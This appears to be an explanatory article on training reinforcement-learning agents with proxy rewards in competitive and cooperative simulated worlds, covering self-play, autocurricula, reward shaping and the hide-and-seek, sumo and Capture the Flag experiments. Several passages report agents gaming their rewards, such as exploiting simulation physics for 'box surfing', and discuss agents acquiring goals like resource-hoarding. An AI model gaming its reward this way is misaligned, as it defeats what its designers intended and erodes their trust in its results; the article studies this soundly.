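# Training AI Agents on Proxy Rewards for Competition and Cooperation

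## Why train on a reward that matters little in itself

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a board game, a simulated world or part of the real world. A reward function scores the agent's actions, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers usually reward something they want done. For example, a robot that should clear an office of empty cans earns a point for each can. But researchers have also trained agents on rewards for things nobody needs, such as winning a game of hide-and-seek in a simulated world, because agents that compete or cooperate for such rewards may learn skills that are useful elsewhere.

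In *Multi-agent safety*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020) described a group of agents in a virtual world that earn reward for gathering virtual food. The agents compete for the food, and to get more of it they might form theories of the simulated physics, invent ways of communicating or build coalitions. Ngo thought that we should be far more interested in those skills than in how much food the agents gather. He found it fairly plausible that training like this would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with cognitive skills about as broad as a person's. He predicted that researchers would use reward functions that matter little in themselves but encourage high-level competition and cooperation.

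He supported this prediction with an argument but no experiment. In the introduction to *Shaping safer goals*, the series that contains the post, he describes the safety techniques he proposes as "speculative brainstorming". He was not describing the prediction, but it is hardly more certain until somebody tests it by training the agents.

### The basic concepts

Each agent in the food world follows a policy, the trained rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. "Walk towards the nearest berry" would be a very simple one. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. In the notation of Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, training should make the following quantity as large as possible for agent $i$:

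$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r_{i,t}\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at time step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. In the food world, $r_{i,t}$ might be 1 whenever the agent picks up food and 0 otherwise. The sum has no terms for physics, language or coalitions, so if an agent learns anything about them, it is because they help it get food.

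Each agent has its own reward function, and how these functions relate determines whether the agents are rivals or partners. If all agents share one reward function, they gain and lose together. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss, as in chess with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Between these extremes are social dilemmas, in which each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts that way. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a prisoner who confesses while the other lies serves 1 year, and the liar serves 8. If both confess, they serve 7 years each, and if both lie, they serve 2 each. Confessing saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does (1 instead of 2, or 7 instead of 8). Two selfish prisoners therefore both confess and serve 7 years each, although they would have served only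 2 each if both had lied.

Self-play means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. An early success was TD-Gammon, the first program to play backgammon competitively with human experts. Self-play is the simplest way to get an autocurriculum. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher chooses to direct learning. In an autocurriculum, new challenges keep arising without a researcher having to choose them, because the other agents are learning too. If one gatherer in the food world learns to steal, its neighbour has to learn to hide its berries, and then the thief has to learn to search.

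### How other learners supply new problems

The word "autocurriculum" and much of the reasoning behind Ngo's prediction come from *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a manifesto by four researchers at the AI company DeepMind. It begins with a one-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a learner who has found it can learn nothing more from the game. Adding a second player, who places a white stone after each black one, turns this into Go itself, which has occupied people for millennia. The board and the aim are the same, but the obstacles now come from an opponent who is also trying to win.

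Solitary Go is an unusually easy game, and a lone learner would take much longer to exhaust a rich three-dimensional world. Leibo and colleagues grant that such worlds have produced agents that find their way through mazes, forage over rough ground and pass memory tests taken from psychology. But they worry that the limit on what a lone learner can learn rises only as people build new and harder environments, which is slow work, much like designing video games. They call this bottleneck "the problem problem". Their case for using other learners therefore rests partly on saving human labour, and it doesn't rule out alternatives. Ngo himself notes that challenges from a complex environment could play the same role for a single agent as challenges from other agents.

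For example, in a two-player zero-sum game, suppose player one has learned the best response to player two's strategy. Player two loses by this and changes strategy. Some other policy is now better for player one, who has to learn again, and once player one has caught up, player two has a reason to change again. Leibo and colleagues call each such shift in the relative worth of policies a challenge. In rock-paper-scissors, responding to the shift takes little skill, since a player only has to show a different hand. In a simulated world, however, a strategy such as guarding one's food consists of a long series of elementary movements that the agent has to learn to string together. When one side changes strategy, the other may therefore have to learn how to carry out a new strategy as well as which one to choose.

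A reinforcement learner normally has to divide its time between actions that have worked before and untried ones that might work better. This is easier when the other players keep changing, because the agent then meets new situations even if it always does what currently looks best. The manifesto calls this "exploration by exploitation". Self-play also provides opponents of about the right strength, since past versions of the learner are neither too weak to teach it anything nor too strong to beat.

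Cooperation can also generate new problems. In a shared fishery, each boat keeps all of any extra catch but bears only a fraction of the damage to the stock, so all of them overfish, and no single boat can prevent this by holding back. The group can solve this problem by punishing those who take too much. But then somebody must take on the work of keeping watch, and everyone would rather leave that to the others, which is a new social dilemma. If the group appoints watchmen, somebody must monitor them too. Leibo and colleagues think that such sequences can keep growing in scope and complexity. They offer less evidence for this than for competition. They cite earlier simulations in which some agents learned to punish over-users, but these show only the first step of the sequence.

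An autocurriculum does not guarantee progress either. In rock-paper-scissors, every move is beaten by another, so a population of learners can cycle through the same challenges forever. Something similar can happen in more complex games if agents forget how to counter old strategies, which is why successful self-play methods generally keep a large and varied set of older opponents. In games with few strategies, players are instead likely to approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and new challenges then stop appearing.

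Go and chess seem large enough to avoid both outcomes. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by self-play, rediscovered several standard patterns known to human experts and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations. But Leibo and colleagues answer "Perhaps not" when they ask whether autocurricula will supply enough variety to solve the problem problem, and they suspect that lasting accumulation also needs something like the long cultural memory of humans. Their best evidence shows that learning can continue for a very long time in big competitive games. Board games can't show whether what agents learn this way is useful outside the game, because a Go program learns only to play Go.

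### Three uses of a reward

Ngo expects researchers who want agents that understand physics and form coalitions to reward something else, such as gathering food, because success at that is much easier to recognise and reward than the development of those skills. A line of code can count food or wins. To reward a theory of physics, the training program would have to detect one in the agent's behaviour or inside its neural network, and do so early, while the theory was still crude and mostly wrong. The researchers would also need to know beforehand which skills to look for. If they reward food instead, any skill that helps the agent gather more of it earns more reward, including skills that nobody thought of.

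Rewarding the skills directly has another danger. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a chess agent that is rewarded for taking the opponent's pieces and may find ways to take them even at the cost of losing the game. A reward for coalitions could fail in much the same way. If the designer counted two agents as allies whenever they stood close together, they could collect the reward by doing so without forming an alliance.

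A designer can have quite different purposes in setting a reward, even within one game. The textbook's advice is to use the reward to state what the designer wants. It is "critical that the rewards we set up truly indicate what we want accomplished", so a chess program should earn reward only for winning. On this view, rewarding an agent for virtual food would seem odd, but it can make sense when the designer has another purpose.

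A company that wants a program to win at chess can give it +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a reward that measures exactly what the company wants. If wins come too rarely for a beginner to learn from, the company might reward captured pieces, because players who capture more tend to win more. That reward is an imperfect measure of what the company wants, and the program may score highly without winning, which is the danger Sutton and Barto describe. A laboratory with no use for a chess program might also train an agent on chess, with the same +1 and −1, in the hope that the agent will learn to plan ahead and then plan better at other work. Here the reward may measure winning perfectly, but the laboratory uses it only as a way to train planning.

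Here, "proxy reward" means a reward that a designer uses for what training on it produces, though a high score is worth little in itself. Elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase more often means an imperfect measure of the wanted result, which fails when a high score no longer goes with that result. A reward used as a training device can fail even when the score is accurate, because the agent may become very good at gathering virtual food and at nothing else. The agent may also learn the wanted skills but use them for unwanted ends.

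The intrinsic value of a reward is how much the rewarded outcome itself matters to the designer, apart from the skills the agent learns in pursuing it. Virtual food has almost no intrinsic value, but other rewards can have more. For example, a company might train an agent on work it can sell and also hope that the agent learns general skills. The reward then partly specifies what the company wants and partly serves as a way to train those skills.

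### The skill claim and the goal claim

Ngo's argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. One, the skill claim, is that proxy rewards that make agents compete and cooperate produce general abilities such as abstraction, memory and an understanding of other minds. Showing this requires evidence of transfer, meaning improvement on tasks outside the training, and not just good play in the training game. Ngo acknowledged in a footnote that agents trained to do very well at hard tasks such as Go and the video game StarCraft did not seem to have very general cognitive skills. He hoped that simulated worlds much richer than a Go board would produce such skills.

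The goal claim is that the goals the agents develop depend more on their interaction than on the reward. Ngo expected the most intelligent behaviour of such agents to respond to pressure from other agents, and he asked how anybody could influence their goals if "most of their behaviour isn't very sensitive to the specific reward function used". For instance, agents from the food world might come to amass resources and seek allies wherever they are, because doing so helped them in almost every situation they encountered. He also argued, partly by analogy with human evolution, that such motives would survive later training.

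The claim about the agent's goal concerns what the trained policy steers towards, especially in new situations where there is no virtual food to gather. Sutton and Barto's textbook leaves little room for this claim because it formalises the agent's goal as maximising its total reward. That is a reasonable convention for defining a training problem, but it does not settle what the policy steers towards once trained.

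Either claim could be true without the other, so results about an agent's skills are little evidence about its goals, and vice versa. An agent trained in the food world might gain excellent general skills but use them only to get food. Or it might hoard and seek allies everywhere but still be useless at any other job.

The goal claim is also the harder one to test, because changing the reward can change how the agents interact. If a designer stops rewarding each agent for its own food and rewards all of them for the group's total, former rivals become partners. Under the goal claim, what the agents are rewarded for, such as food, matters little, but who gains at whose expense can still matter. A fair test would replace the food with, say, coloured stones, keep the rules of competition the same, and compare how the two sets of agents behave outside the training world. A companion test would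 keep the food and change only the other agents.

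## How a reward can be chosen for its effect on learning

Someone training agents in the food world could reward berries, coloured stones, wins at hide-and-seek, or countless mixtures of them. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) draws on evolution to define the best reward, which need not be valuable in itself. Animals play and explore although neither feeds them directly, probably because a liking for these activities helped their ancestors reproduce. Such likings guide what an animal learns during its life, and they spread if they help it reproduce.

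### Scoring a reward by what it teaches

Singh and colleagues separate two functions that designers usually treat as one. The designer has a scoring function, which they call fitness, and applies it to everything the agent does over its whole life. The agent learns from a different function, the reward, and the designer may choose whichever reward makes the score come out highest. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of the same work, write this choice as

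$$r_A^{*}=\arg\max_{r_A\in\mathcal{R}_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, including its learning method, and $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions the designer considers for it. $E$ is an environment drawn at random from $P$, a distribution over the environments in which the agent should do well. The agent learns in $E$ from the reward function $r_A$, and $h$ is the resulting history, including the agent's early mistakes. $F(h)$ is the designer's score for that history. The two $\mathbb{E}$ symbols are averages, one over environments and one over the chance events within each. The $\arg\max$ selects the reward function with the highest average score, $r_A^{*}$.

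For each candidate reward, the designer trains fresh agents on it in many environments and averages their scores. One candidate is the designer's own score used as a reward, so the best candidate's average can't be lower than that one's. Singh and colleagues ran simulations to see whether another candidate could do better.

In one of them, the agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid, divided by walls into four rooms with gaps between them. Food is always in one corner and water in another, but the corners differ between environments. A meal stops the agent's hunger for one time step. A drink usually lasts longer, since thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The designer's score is the number of time steps at which the agent is not hungry. Drinking doesn't add to the score, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, so it can't simply stay beside the food.

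Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let the agents live for 75,000 steps. The designer's score did very poorly as a reward. This was the best reward function they found:

| Agent's state | Designer's score | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
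| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows matter most because the agent is hungry nearly all the time. A hungry agent loses 0.05 per step while thirsty but only 0.01 after a drink, so drinking raises its reward at once, before it gets back to the food. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalized thirst, and a difference of 0.04 worked best. Some other reward functions made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agents ate too rarely. The penalty builds in the fact that water helps in all these environments, but the agent still has to learn where the water is.

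A second simulation is closer to Ngo's food world, because for half its life the agent can do nothing that the designer values. Two boxes in corners of the same grid stay empty for the first 10,000 steps. For the next 10,000, every closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. The designer's score is the number of meals. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave 0.3 or 0.5 after a meal, depending on how many boxes were open, and −0.05 for most hungry steps, but only −0.01 while a box was half open. This smaller penalty gave the agent a slight incentive to open boxes even when they were empty. When food appeared, the agent had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them, and it then ate at a nearly constant rate. Agents with the best reward based on hunger alone still had to learn when food appeared that opening boxes leads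 to food.

Both worlds are tiny, and in both the best reward is still given partly for food. But a proxy reward can have nothing in common with what the designer wants, because $F$ in the formula can be any function of the history. For example, a designer could let agents compete for virtual food, then judge them only by their results on other tasks. Those tasks could be a long series of tests for planning and memory, which would be too slow to use as a reward at every step but would need to be run only once per trained agent.

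In the food world, a new reward also changes how the other gatherers behave, so the designer has to treat the whole group's training as one learning procedure and score the result.

### Why a different reward can help

An agent can serve its designer better by pursuing a goal other than the designer's. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the agent's limitations. They put a simulated bird in a small world of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the worm may be as many as eight steps away.

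Sorg and colleagues compared a reward for eating with a mixed reward that could also include a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place. A bird that couldn't plan moved at random under either reward. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead did as well as possible with the reward for eating alone. The mixed reward helped greatly between these extremes, because it made the bird search systematically when no worm was within its planning range. In some cases it helped at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

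In another experiment, the bird could plan any distance ahead, but it saw the worm only when it stood on the same square and couldn't remember which corridors it had just searched. With a reward for eating alone, it ate about 9 worms per million steps, compared with the 6,000 it would have found by moving at random. The best mixed reward, which put most of its weight on trying actions the bird had not taken recently, raised this to about 74,500. A bird that could remember where it had looked ate about 115,300, so the mixed reward made up for much of the missing memory.

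Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal. Proxy rewards may remain useful even as AI improves, because their usefulness depends on how limited the agent is during training, and an untrained network in a rich simulated world is very limited. The conjecture also assumes that the designer could use the real goal as the reward, which nobody can do if the goal is general intelligence.

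A more practical problem is that the search takes a lot of computation, since every candidate reward needs its own training runs. Later researchers tried only a small fraction of the possible rewards. For example, Jaderberg and colleagues evolved rewards for agents that play Capture the Flag, a method that *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) lists alongside the work of Singh and colleagues. More recently, researchers have had language models write reward functions as computer code, look at how the trained agents did, and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such methods, includes a run in which a language model wrote eight rewards to train a simulated robot to press a button. The resulting policies had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

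A better search helps only if the designer's score measures the right thing. In the same comparison, two of the researchers watched recordings of simulated robots that were meant to walk, crawl or do other tasks. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. Two raters are very few, but the hand-written policies show that a policy can earn a high score without behaving as the designers wanted. A score for general skills would probably be even harder to get right.

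### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers have long added rewards to make learning easier, a practice called reward shaping. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) mention that it was used early on to train a robot to press keys, a group of mobile robots to forage, and an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The bicycle example became a standard warning, because the agent could ride in a loop and repeatedly collect the extra reward for progress.

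In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that rules this out. In the notation of Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. It could be higher the closer the bicycle is to the goal, for instance. An agent that moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ then receives, in addition to its ordinary reward,

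$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor the agent already uses. To see what this does, add up the extra rewards along a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, and discount each one as usual:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials of the states between the first and the last cancel. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when it arrives at $s_1$ and loses the same amount when it leaves. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. If the task has an end, the designer can give the final state a potential of zero. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the agent started, not on what it did. All policies gain or lose this same amount, so the best policy does not change.

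For example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potential be 1 at the start and 2 one step closer to the goal. A step forward earns $0.9\times 2-1=0.8$, and a step back earns $0.9\times 1-2=-1.1$. An agent that goes back and forth forever gets a discounted total of −1. An agent that stays at the start forever loses 0.1 at every step and gets the same total, so riding in a loop no longer gains anything.

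Shaping can still change how fast an agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko cite a proof by Wiewiora that, for a common family of learning methods, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with higher estimates for states of high potential. The agent then tries promising routes earlier. But Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the benefit varies with the agent's initial estimates and the ordinary rewards, and that shifting all the potentials by the same amount can increase it.

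With several agents there is usually no single best policy, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko proved a weaker guarantee, that the extra rewards do not change the game's Nash equilibria. If every agent but one keeps its policy fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary one-agent problem, where the extra rewards cancel as before and do not change its best reply. This holds for each agent, so the same sets of policies are best replies to one another.

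However, the agents may end up in a different equilibrium. Suppose two gatherers can pick berries only together, at either a large bush or a small one. Meeting at either bush is an equilibrium, because a gatherer who goes to the other bush alone gets nothing. Shaping can't create a third equilibrium, but it can make the gatherers try the large bush earlier and settle there. Devlin and Kudenko also cite earlier experiments in which shaping made groups more likely to reach an equilibrium with higher rewards.

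Proxy rewards don't have this guarantee. A penalty for every thirsty step doesn't cancel out, because an agent that stays thirsty for longer loses more. A reward that blends each agent's own gains with its group's doesn't cancel out either. When researchers reward only wins at hide-and-seek, there is no original task whose best policy they could preserve. They have to train the agents and test whether the resulting skills are useful.

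### Why winning stays informative in self-play

An agent can't learn from a reward that is the same whatever it does. Many learning methods make this explicit by comparing each result with the expected result. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a method to train language models on two-player games. After each game, the method adjusts the policy in proportion to $R-b$, where $R$ is the result and $b$ is an estimate of the average result. The moves the agent played become more likely if $R$ is higher than $b$ and less likely if it is lower.

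Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, leave out draws, and let $p$ be the probability of winning. The average result is then $p$, so a win exceeds it by $1-p$ and a loss falls short by $p$. The average squared difference, called the variance, is

$$p\,(1-p)^2+(1-p)\,p^2=p\,(1-p)$$

Against an equal opponent, $p$ is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, its maximum. Against an opponent that the agent beats 99% of the time, the variance is 0.0099, about 25 times lower. Each win then barely changes the policy, and most of the information comes from the rare losses. In a batch of 20 such games, there is an 82% chance that the agent wins them all. If the method uses the batch's own average as $b$, every difference is then zero and the agent learns nothing from the batch. The same is true, with wins and losses swapped, against an opponent that wins 99% of the time.

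Self-play avoids both problems, because an opponent that is always about as strong as the learner keeps $p$ around one half. If the game favours whoever moves first, the two sides have different chances of winning even though the players are equally skilled, and the method needs a separate $b$ for each side, as Li and colleagues point out.

Variance in the reward is necessary for learning, but it isn't enough. If two agents bet on a fair coin, each wins half the time and the variance stays at 0.25, but they have nothing to learn because no choice affects the result. A win-or-lose reward is informative only if better play makes winning more likely.

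### Cycles, plateaus and narrow tricks

Even when better play does make winning more likely, an agent can beat its latest opponent without becoming better overall. This is how agents learning rock-paper-scissors end up cycling through the same strategies. Leibo and colleagues cite an analysis of Go programs, including versions of AlphaGo and an earlier program called Zen, which also found that the programs' strengths do not form a simple ranking. In the simplest such case, A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

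Leibo and colleagues describe one method, Policy Space Response Oracles, for building the varied set of opponents that guards against such cycles. The method keeps a table of how every policy so far does against every other and computes an equilibrium for this table, usually a random mixture of the policies. It then trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds the new policy to the table, and repeats the process.

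In rock-paper-scissors, the table might begin with rock alone. The best reply is paper, which joins the table. Between rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next policy to join is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy can beat this mixture, so the method stops here instead of cycling through the three moves. In a large game like Go, the same procedure rewards policies that can deal with many kinds of opponent. It can take a lot of computation, though, since 100 policies already make 4,950 pairs to compare.

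Self-play can also reach a plateau. An agent may have a mediocre strategy that every small change makes worse, although a very different strategy would be much better. The copy it plays against has the same weakness and doesn't expose it. Each still wins half its games, with a variance of 0.25, so the plateau doesn't show in the win rate. To detect it, researchers have to test the agent against fixed opponents or on other tasks.

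Leibo and colleagues describe one way for agents to get past a plateau in learning, called Malthusian reinforcement learning. It lets successful groups of agents grow in number, so that they crowd the environment and compete harder for its resources. A strategy that worked well for a few agents may then stop working, which gives them an incentive to look for another. The method requires a game in which the number of agents affects how well a strategy works, which rules out two-player chess.

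Agents may also keep getting better at something that is useless elsewhere. A gatherer in the food world might learn that its rivals always turn left at a wall, and wait for them there. This trick would work less often against varied opponents, since some would turn right. But a trick that exploits an error in the simulated physics might work against every opponent, in which case a larger population would not help and the designer would have to vary the world as well. Some evidence for this comes from language models, where Li and colleagues found that transfer increased with the number of kinds of game in training.

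### The agent's own goal

Sorg and colleagues, like Sutton and Barto's textbook, define the agent's goal as its reward. This definition doesn't determine what a trained agent will pursue in a new situation. The optimal reward problem doesn't determine this either, because $F(h)$ depends only on what the agent did in the environments where it trained.

Two agents trained in the world with food and water could have different goals, with one drinking only because it can't eat while thirsty and the other seeking water for its own sake. Both walk back and forth between the same two corners, so they can have identical histories and get the same score. In a world where thirst does no harm, the first would stay beside the food and the second would still leave it to drink. A designer who thought of this could add such a world to $P$ and choose a reward that does well there too. But the designer would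 have to foresee every situation in which the two goals lead to different behavior, and an agent with general skills is likely to encounter some that nobody foresaw.

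## Simulated worlds that reward beating opponents

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built several worlds that resemble Ngo's food world. They put agents with untrained neural networks into three-dimensional simulations and rewarded them for beating each other at sumo, Capture the Flag or hide-and-seek, to see whether competition would teach balance, teamwork and tool use. These experiments are now dated, but their agents began with no knowledge, so they must have learned all their skills in the simulation. Newer self-play research, such as that of Li and colleagues in 2026, starts from language models that already know a great deal.

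### A helper reward that fades out

An agent that can't stand up learns nothing from a reward for winning. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) had to solve this problem in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* to train two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid with 17 powered joints, in four two-player contests. In sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. In a penalty shootout, one agent kicks a ball and the other defends the goal. The other two contests are a race to opposite ends of a field and a game in which one agent blocks the other's way. The winner usually gets 1,000 points at the end and the loser gets −1,000. An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so to win as a kicker it would have to walk to the ball and send it past the defender by luck.

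Bansal and colleagues therefore gave the agents a helper reward at every step for basics such as standing and moving forward, and faded it out as training went on:

$$r_t=\alpha\,s_t+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the helper reward at step $t$, $R$ is the reward for the result of the contest, and $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 at the last step and 0 before it. The weight $\alpha$ falls steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in the shootout, and after that only the result counts. Agents typically spent 10 to 15% of their training with the helper reward, which Bansal and colleagues found to be necessary.

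They also trained agents that kept the full helper reward until the end of training, in addition to the reward for winning. In sumo and the shootout, these agents lost clearly to those whose helper reward had faded. The sumo wrestlers had learned only to stand and to move towards the centre of the ring. In the shootout, the defender stayed on its feet but didn't defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which was easy to stop.

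The size of the helper rewards suggests why. A humanoid wrestler earned 5 points for every step it spent upright, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and some small penalties. Standing for 200 steps therefore earned 1,000 points, as much as a win, but sooner. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Bansal and colleagues used, those steps are worth about 633 points at the start of the bout, while a win at the end of them is worth about 367. The kicker lost points for its distance from the ball, so a good kick lowered its reward, while carrying the ball did not.

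Neither reward has the cancelling form that Ng, Harada and Russell found, so keeping either one throughout training changes which policy is best. An agent needs the helper reward until it can reach the real one. After that, the helper reward becomes a second target, and the agent may pursue whichever part of it is easiest to collect. Fading it out kept the early benefit and removed the distortion. The designers still influenced the style of play by giving a successful defender 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for being on its feet at the end, because this made its movements look more realistic.

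The choice of training opponent also affected how well the agents played. Humanoid wrestlers that practised only against the latest version of their opponent later won 25% of their games against wrestlers trained in other ways, while those that practised against random versions from the second half of the opponent's training history won 63%. Choosing versions from the whole history worked best for the ants but not for the humanoids, probably because early humanoids fall over by themselves and a wrestler learns nothing from beating them.

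### Letting wins choose the helper reward

Bansal and colleagues wrote their helper rewards by hand and faded them on a fixed schedule. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, let the helper rewards evolve. Their agents played Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. In training, two teams of two players try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player acts 4,500 times in a match before it learns whether its team won, and agents rewarded only for the match result learned nothing.

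Each agent therefore had its own table of 13 rewards to receive during play, one for each kind of event, such as picking up the flag or seeing an opponent capture one. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once and regularly compared them in pairs. If one agent would probably lose to the other, it copied the other's policy and table, and each copied reward then had a small chance of rising or falling by 20%. Tables that led to wins therefore spread through the population. This is Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem with winning as the designer's score, except that evolution searches for the reward while the agents are learning.

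The best reward table changed as the agents improved. Early on, picking up the opponents' flag had a large weight. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled. This fits the lesson from sumo that rewards helpful to a beginner can hold back an expert.

Jaderberg and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. One comparison used a game called fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. None of the agents in this table had trained on it:

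| Training on Capture the Flag | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|
| Self-play, standard Quake points as reward | 9 |
| Population of agents, standard Quake points | 14 |
| Population of agents, evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works at two speeds | 37 |

Evolving the rewards raised the score from 14 to 23, and changing the network had an even larger effect. Agents with the new network that had trained only on fetch collected 44 flags, and those that had trained on the full game came fairly close. But fetch is part of Capture the Flag and uses the same kind of map, so at least some of the skill should carry over.

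The full agents were also strong against people. In a tournament with 40 human players, on maps that neither side had seen before, teams of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. Part of this advantage came from speed and aim. The agents hit 80% of their tagging attempts, compared with 48% for humans, and responded to a new opponent in about half the time. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about human level, the agents still won more often than people did. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, later trained agents with a 267-millisecond delay in what they saw, and strong human players won only 21% of games against them. Tournament participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than human teammates.

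Two professional game testers practised together for six hours on one complicated map, diagrammed the routes the agents used most, and planned their own to avoid them. They then beat the agents consistently. On maps that changed from game to game, they found no such plan and won 25% of games. The agents had therefore learned something more general than a set of maps, but they were predictable enough for patient opponents to exploit.

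### Six strategies from one game

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), agents play hide-and-seek with objects they can move, whereas players of Capture the Flag can do little to change their surroundings. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a space with randomly placed walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can move around, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

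At each time step, every hider earns +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite. A game, or episode, lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything, so the hiders have time to prepare. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, that is the whole reward. It doesn't mention boxes or ramps, yet the agents went through six stages, most of which depend on them:

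| Stage | New strategy | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early on |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the forts | About 380 million |
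| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build | Later still |

In hide-and-seek, agents on the same team divided the work, for instance by each bringing a box to the building site. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

The reward, like the win rate in self-play, was a poor measure of this progress. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had found the last defence, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. To see what the agents were learning, Baker and colleagues had to track how often they moved and locked objects.

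Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth, "box surfing", depends on a quirk of the simulation that lets an agent push itself along even when its feet are off the ground. A seeker climbs from a locked ramp onto a box, grips it and moves it across the floor to the fort. Real boxes can't be moved this way, and the sixth stage is a defence against the same trick, so two of the six stages have no bearing on real objects. Baker and colleagues also report that hiders ran out of the play area behind a shield of boxes, and that agents exploited inaccuracies in the physics. Ngo imagined agents forming theories of their world's physics, and these agents did learn how their world behaved, including its errors.

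### What the stages needed

The simple reward worked only with a lot of experience and a suitable world. In one measurement, the agents needed 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours on OpenAI's distributed system to reach the fourth stage. Each network update normally used 64,000 short stretches of play. Training worked almost as well with 32,000 but never succeeded with 16,000 or 8,000. It also relied on a second network that received information about the whole world, including objects the agents couldn't see, and predicted future reward. When Baker and colleagues restricted this network to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past using ramps.

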